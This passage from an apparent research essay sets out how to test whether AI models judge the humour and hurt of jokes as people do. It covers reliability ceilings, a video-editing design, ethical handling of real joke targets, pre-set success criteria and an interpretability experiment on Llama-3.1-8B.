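Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, provides a formula for ratings that are spread unevenly:

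ceiling = √((V − E) / V).

V is how much the average ratings vary between items, and E is the part of that variation that comes from having a limited number of raters. He recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each, so the joke test would need about 50 jokes. In one of his examples, a program that rates speech quality scored 0.87 overall but only 0.39 on recordings with bursts of distortion. The ceiling for those recordings was also lower, at 0.70, so disagreement among the raters explains only part of the drop.

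The ceiling for context shifts is usually much lower than the one for ratings. Suppose 25 people rate each joke in each of two contexts, and their ratings of the same joke in the same context have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Each average then has a random error of about 1.5/√25 = 0.3 points. If the jokes' true offence levels also have a standard deviation of 1.5, the reliability of the ratings is 1.5²/(1.5² + 0.3²) = 0.96, and the ceiling is 0.98.

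A context shift is one average minus another, so it contains the errors of both. If the true shifts have a standard deviation of 0.4, the reliability of the measured shifts is 0.4²/(0.4² + 2 × 0.3²) = 0.47. The ceiling on a model's correlation with them is the square root of that, 0.69. A correlation of 0.6 would therefore be excellent for the shifts, though it would be poor for the ratings.

The model's own inconsistency lowers the ceiling further. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) estimates the ceiling by multiplying the reliability of people's ratings by the model's and taking the square root. If the model's shifts have a reliability of 0.8, the ceiling in the example falls from 0.69 to √(0.47 × 0.8) = 0.61. Averaging more of the model's answers would reduce this effect.

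A model can also do as well as a person while falling well short of a perfect score. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) therefore compares models with both a perfect predictor and a typical individual rater, whose judgments are much noisier than a group average. A developer that says its model judges jokes "at human level" should say which comparison it means.

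Researchers could also split the raters in half, fit the regression to each half, and measure how far apart the two sets of effects are. If the model's effects are no further from people's than the halves' are from each other, there is little evidence that the model weighs the facts differently from people. Each half should contain a similar mix of people, and if the test is meant to represent a particular audience, all the raters should come from that audience.

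### Changing the same clip

A video test could follow the same plan, with one clip of the fall edited in different ways. An actor would play Pettifer, filmed from behind so that changes to the laughter wouldn't clash with her expression.

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Sound | The hall's natural sound; circus music added |
| Caption | "Councillor falls at public meeting"; "Closer to the voters" |
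| Laughter | None; Pettifer laughing; a crowd jeering |
| Label | "Real footage"; "Staged with actors"; "Generated by AI" |

That makes 36 versions. McGraw and colleagues' experiment with "real" and "fake" photographs is a good precedent for the label. But an AI label does more than indicate that nobody got hurt, because some viewers dislike AI-generated videos in general and might object to the clip for that reason. The "staged" label helps separate these effects because it also indicates that the fall was not a real accident, but without referring to AI.

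Before judging a model, researchers should check what input it receives. Wu and colleagues gave their models twelve still frames and a transcript from each video. If a model gave the same answer for all the sound versions, that might be because it never received the music.

Researchers could also show some people exactly what the model gets, such as twelve frames and a transcript. If those people also miss the mockery, the model needs better input. If they notice it and the model doesn't, the model has probably misjudged its input. No published study of humor seems to have made this comparison.

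### How to include real targets safely

To test whether a model can predict hurt, researchers need people who have been the target of a joke, but they shouldn't mock anyone just to measure how much it hurts.

A safer approach is to ask volunteers for jokes that other people have already made about them. In one of the 2012 humor experiments, people similarly described incidents from their own lives. Each volunteer would say privately how much the joke hurt at the time, how much it hurts now, and what an outsider would need to know to understand why. The researchers would replace names and identifying details, and the volunteer would check the result before it went to raters and models. Volunteers should be able to withdraw their jokes until publication, and should see strangers' ratings only if they ask.

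The model would then predict how hurt each person was, first without the background information and then with it. A good model's predictions should become more accurate with background information such as the fact that the fall was the first sign of an illness. Researchers should also compare the model's average prediction with the volunteers' average, because a correlation would not show whether the model consistently underestimates hurt.

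Researchers could ask volunteers, both targets and onlookers, how they would have felt if someone else had told the same joke. This would avoid randomly assigning people to be mocked by friends or strangers, which researchers can't do. The answers would be less reliable than real reactions because people may not know how they would feel, but they would still show whether targets and onlookers expect the teller to matter in the same way.

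People who volunteer such jokes probably cope with mockery better than most, and they may keep the most painful examples to themselves. The test would then underestimate how much jokes hurt. Paying more for crueler jokes would be a bad solution because it would encourage people to relive humiliation. Invented targets are better for the most severe jokes, although nobody can then check the predicted hurt.

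A joke about a volunteer might also reveal something about her sister, who never agreed to take part. If researchers send the joke to a commercial model, the company may keep a copy, so they should use a model on their own computers or a service that promises not to store the data. They should also protect raters, as Wu and colleagues did by warning their annotators about harmful videos in advance and letting them pause or skip any they found disturbing. At the end of the video test, researchers should tell participants who saw a false label that it was false.

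### Which results would count?

Researchers should decide what would count as success before they see any results. Otherwise, with six variables, four questions and several models, they could almost certainly find some result that resembles human judgment.

| Part of the test | Evidence for the model | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Context shifts | They match people's in direction and roughly in size | They are near zero or go the wrong way |
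| Severity and time | Time affects severe and mild events differently, as it does for people | Time makes every joke seem funnier |
| Labels and scenes | A fact has a similar effect however the vignette expresses it | Only an explicit label has an effect |
| Irrelevant details | They change answers no more than repeating the question does | They change answers as much as consent or closeness does |
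| New jokes and names | The shifts stay about the same | The shifts mostly disappear |
| Missing facts | The model asks about facts that affect people's verdicts | It never asks, or always does |
| Real targets | It predicts their reported hurt and improves with background | It predicts only what onlookers think |

If a model's ratings didn't depend on who told the joke in 50 cases where people's ratings clearly did, that would be strong evidence that it doesn't use the right cues, however well its ratings correlated with theirs. A model whose ratings shifted as people's did on familiar jokes but not on new ones may have memorized typical verdicts. Good explanations from the model wouldn't make up for either failure.

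If people's judgments don't clearly shift when a variable in the context changes, the test cannot show whether a model handles that variable correctly. A model that gives its own verdict also shouldn't copy every shift in people's judgments, such as minding a cruel joke less when they dislike the target.

Passing the test would show that a model responds to the right facts, at least in situations like those tested, but not how it reaches its answers. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities argued that existing tests do not prove moral competence. According to UAB, the university where one of them works, they think public trust depends on showing "how and why a model responds to a moral scenario".

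Sauter and Schirmer recorded the numbers that Llama-3.1-8B computes internally when it processes a dilemma with and without added context, then combined the differences into a single pattern. Adding more of this pattern made the model's context shifts larger, while subtracting it reduced them to zero or reversed them. The model's scores on general tests fell by 1 to 3 percentage points.

Researchers could look for a similar pattern for Pettifer's consent. If removing that pattern made the model judge approved and unapproved jokes the same way, while leaving its other judgments mostly intact, that would be good evidence that the model had been using her consent. This test requires access to a model's internal workings, which outside researchers usually don't have for leading commercial models.
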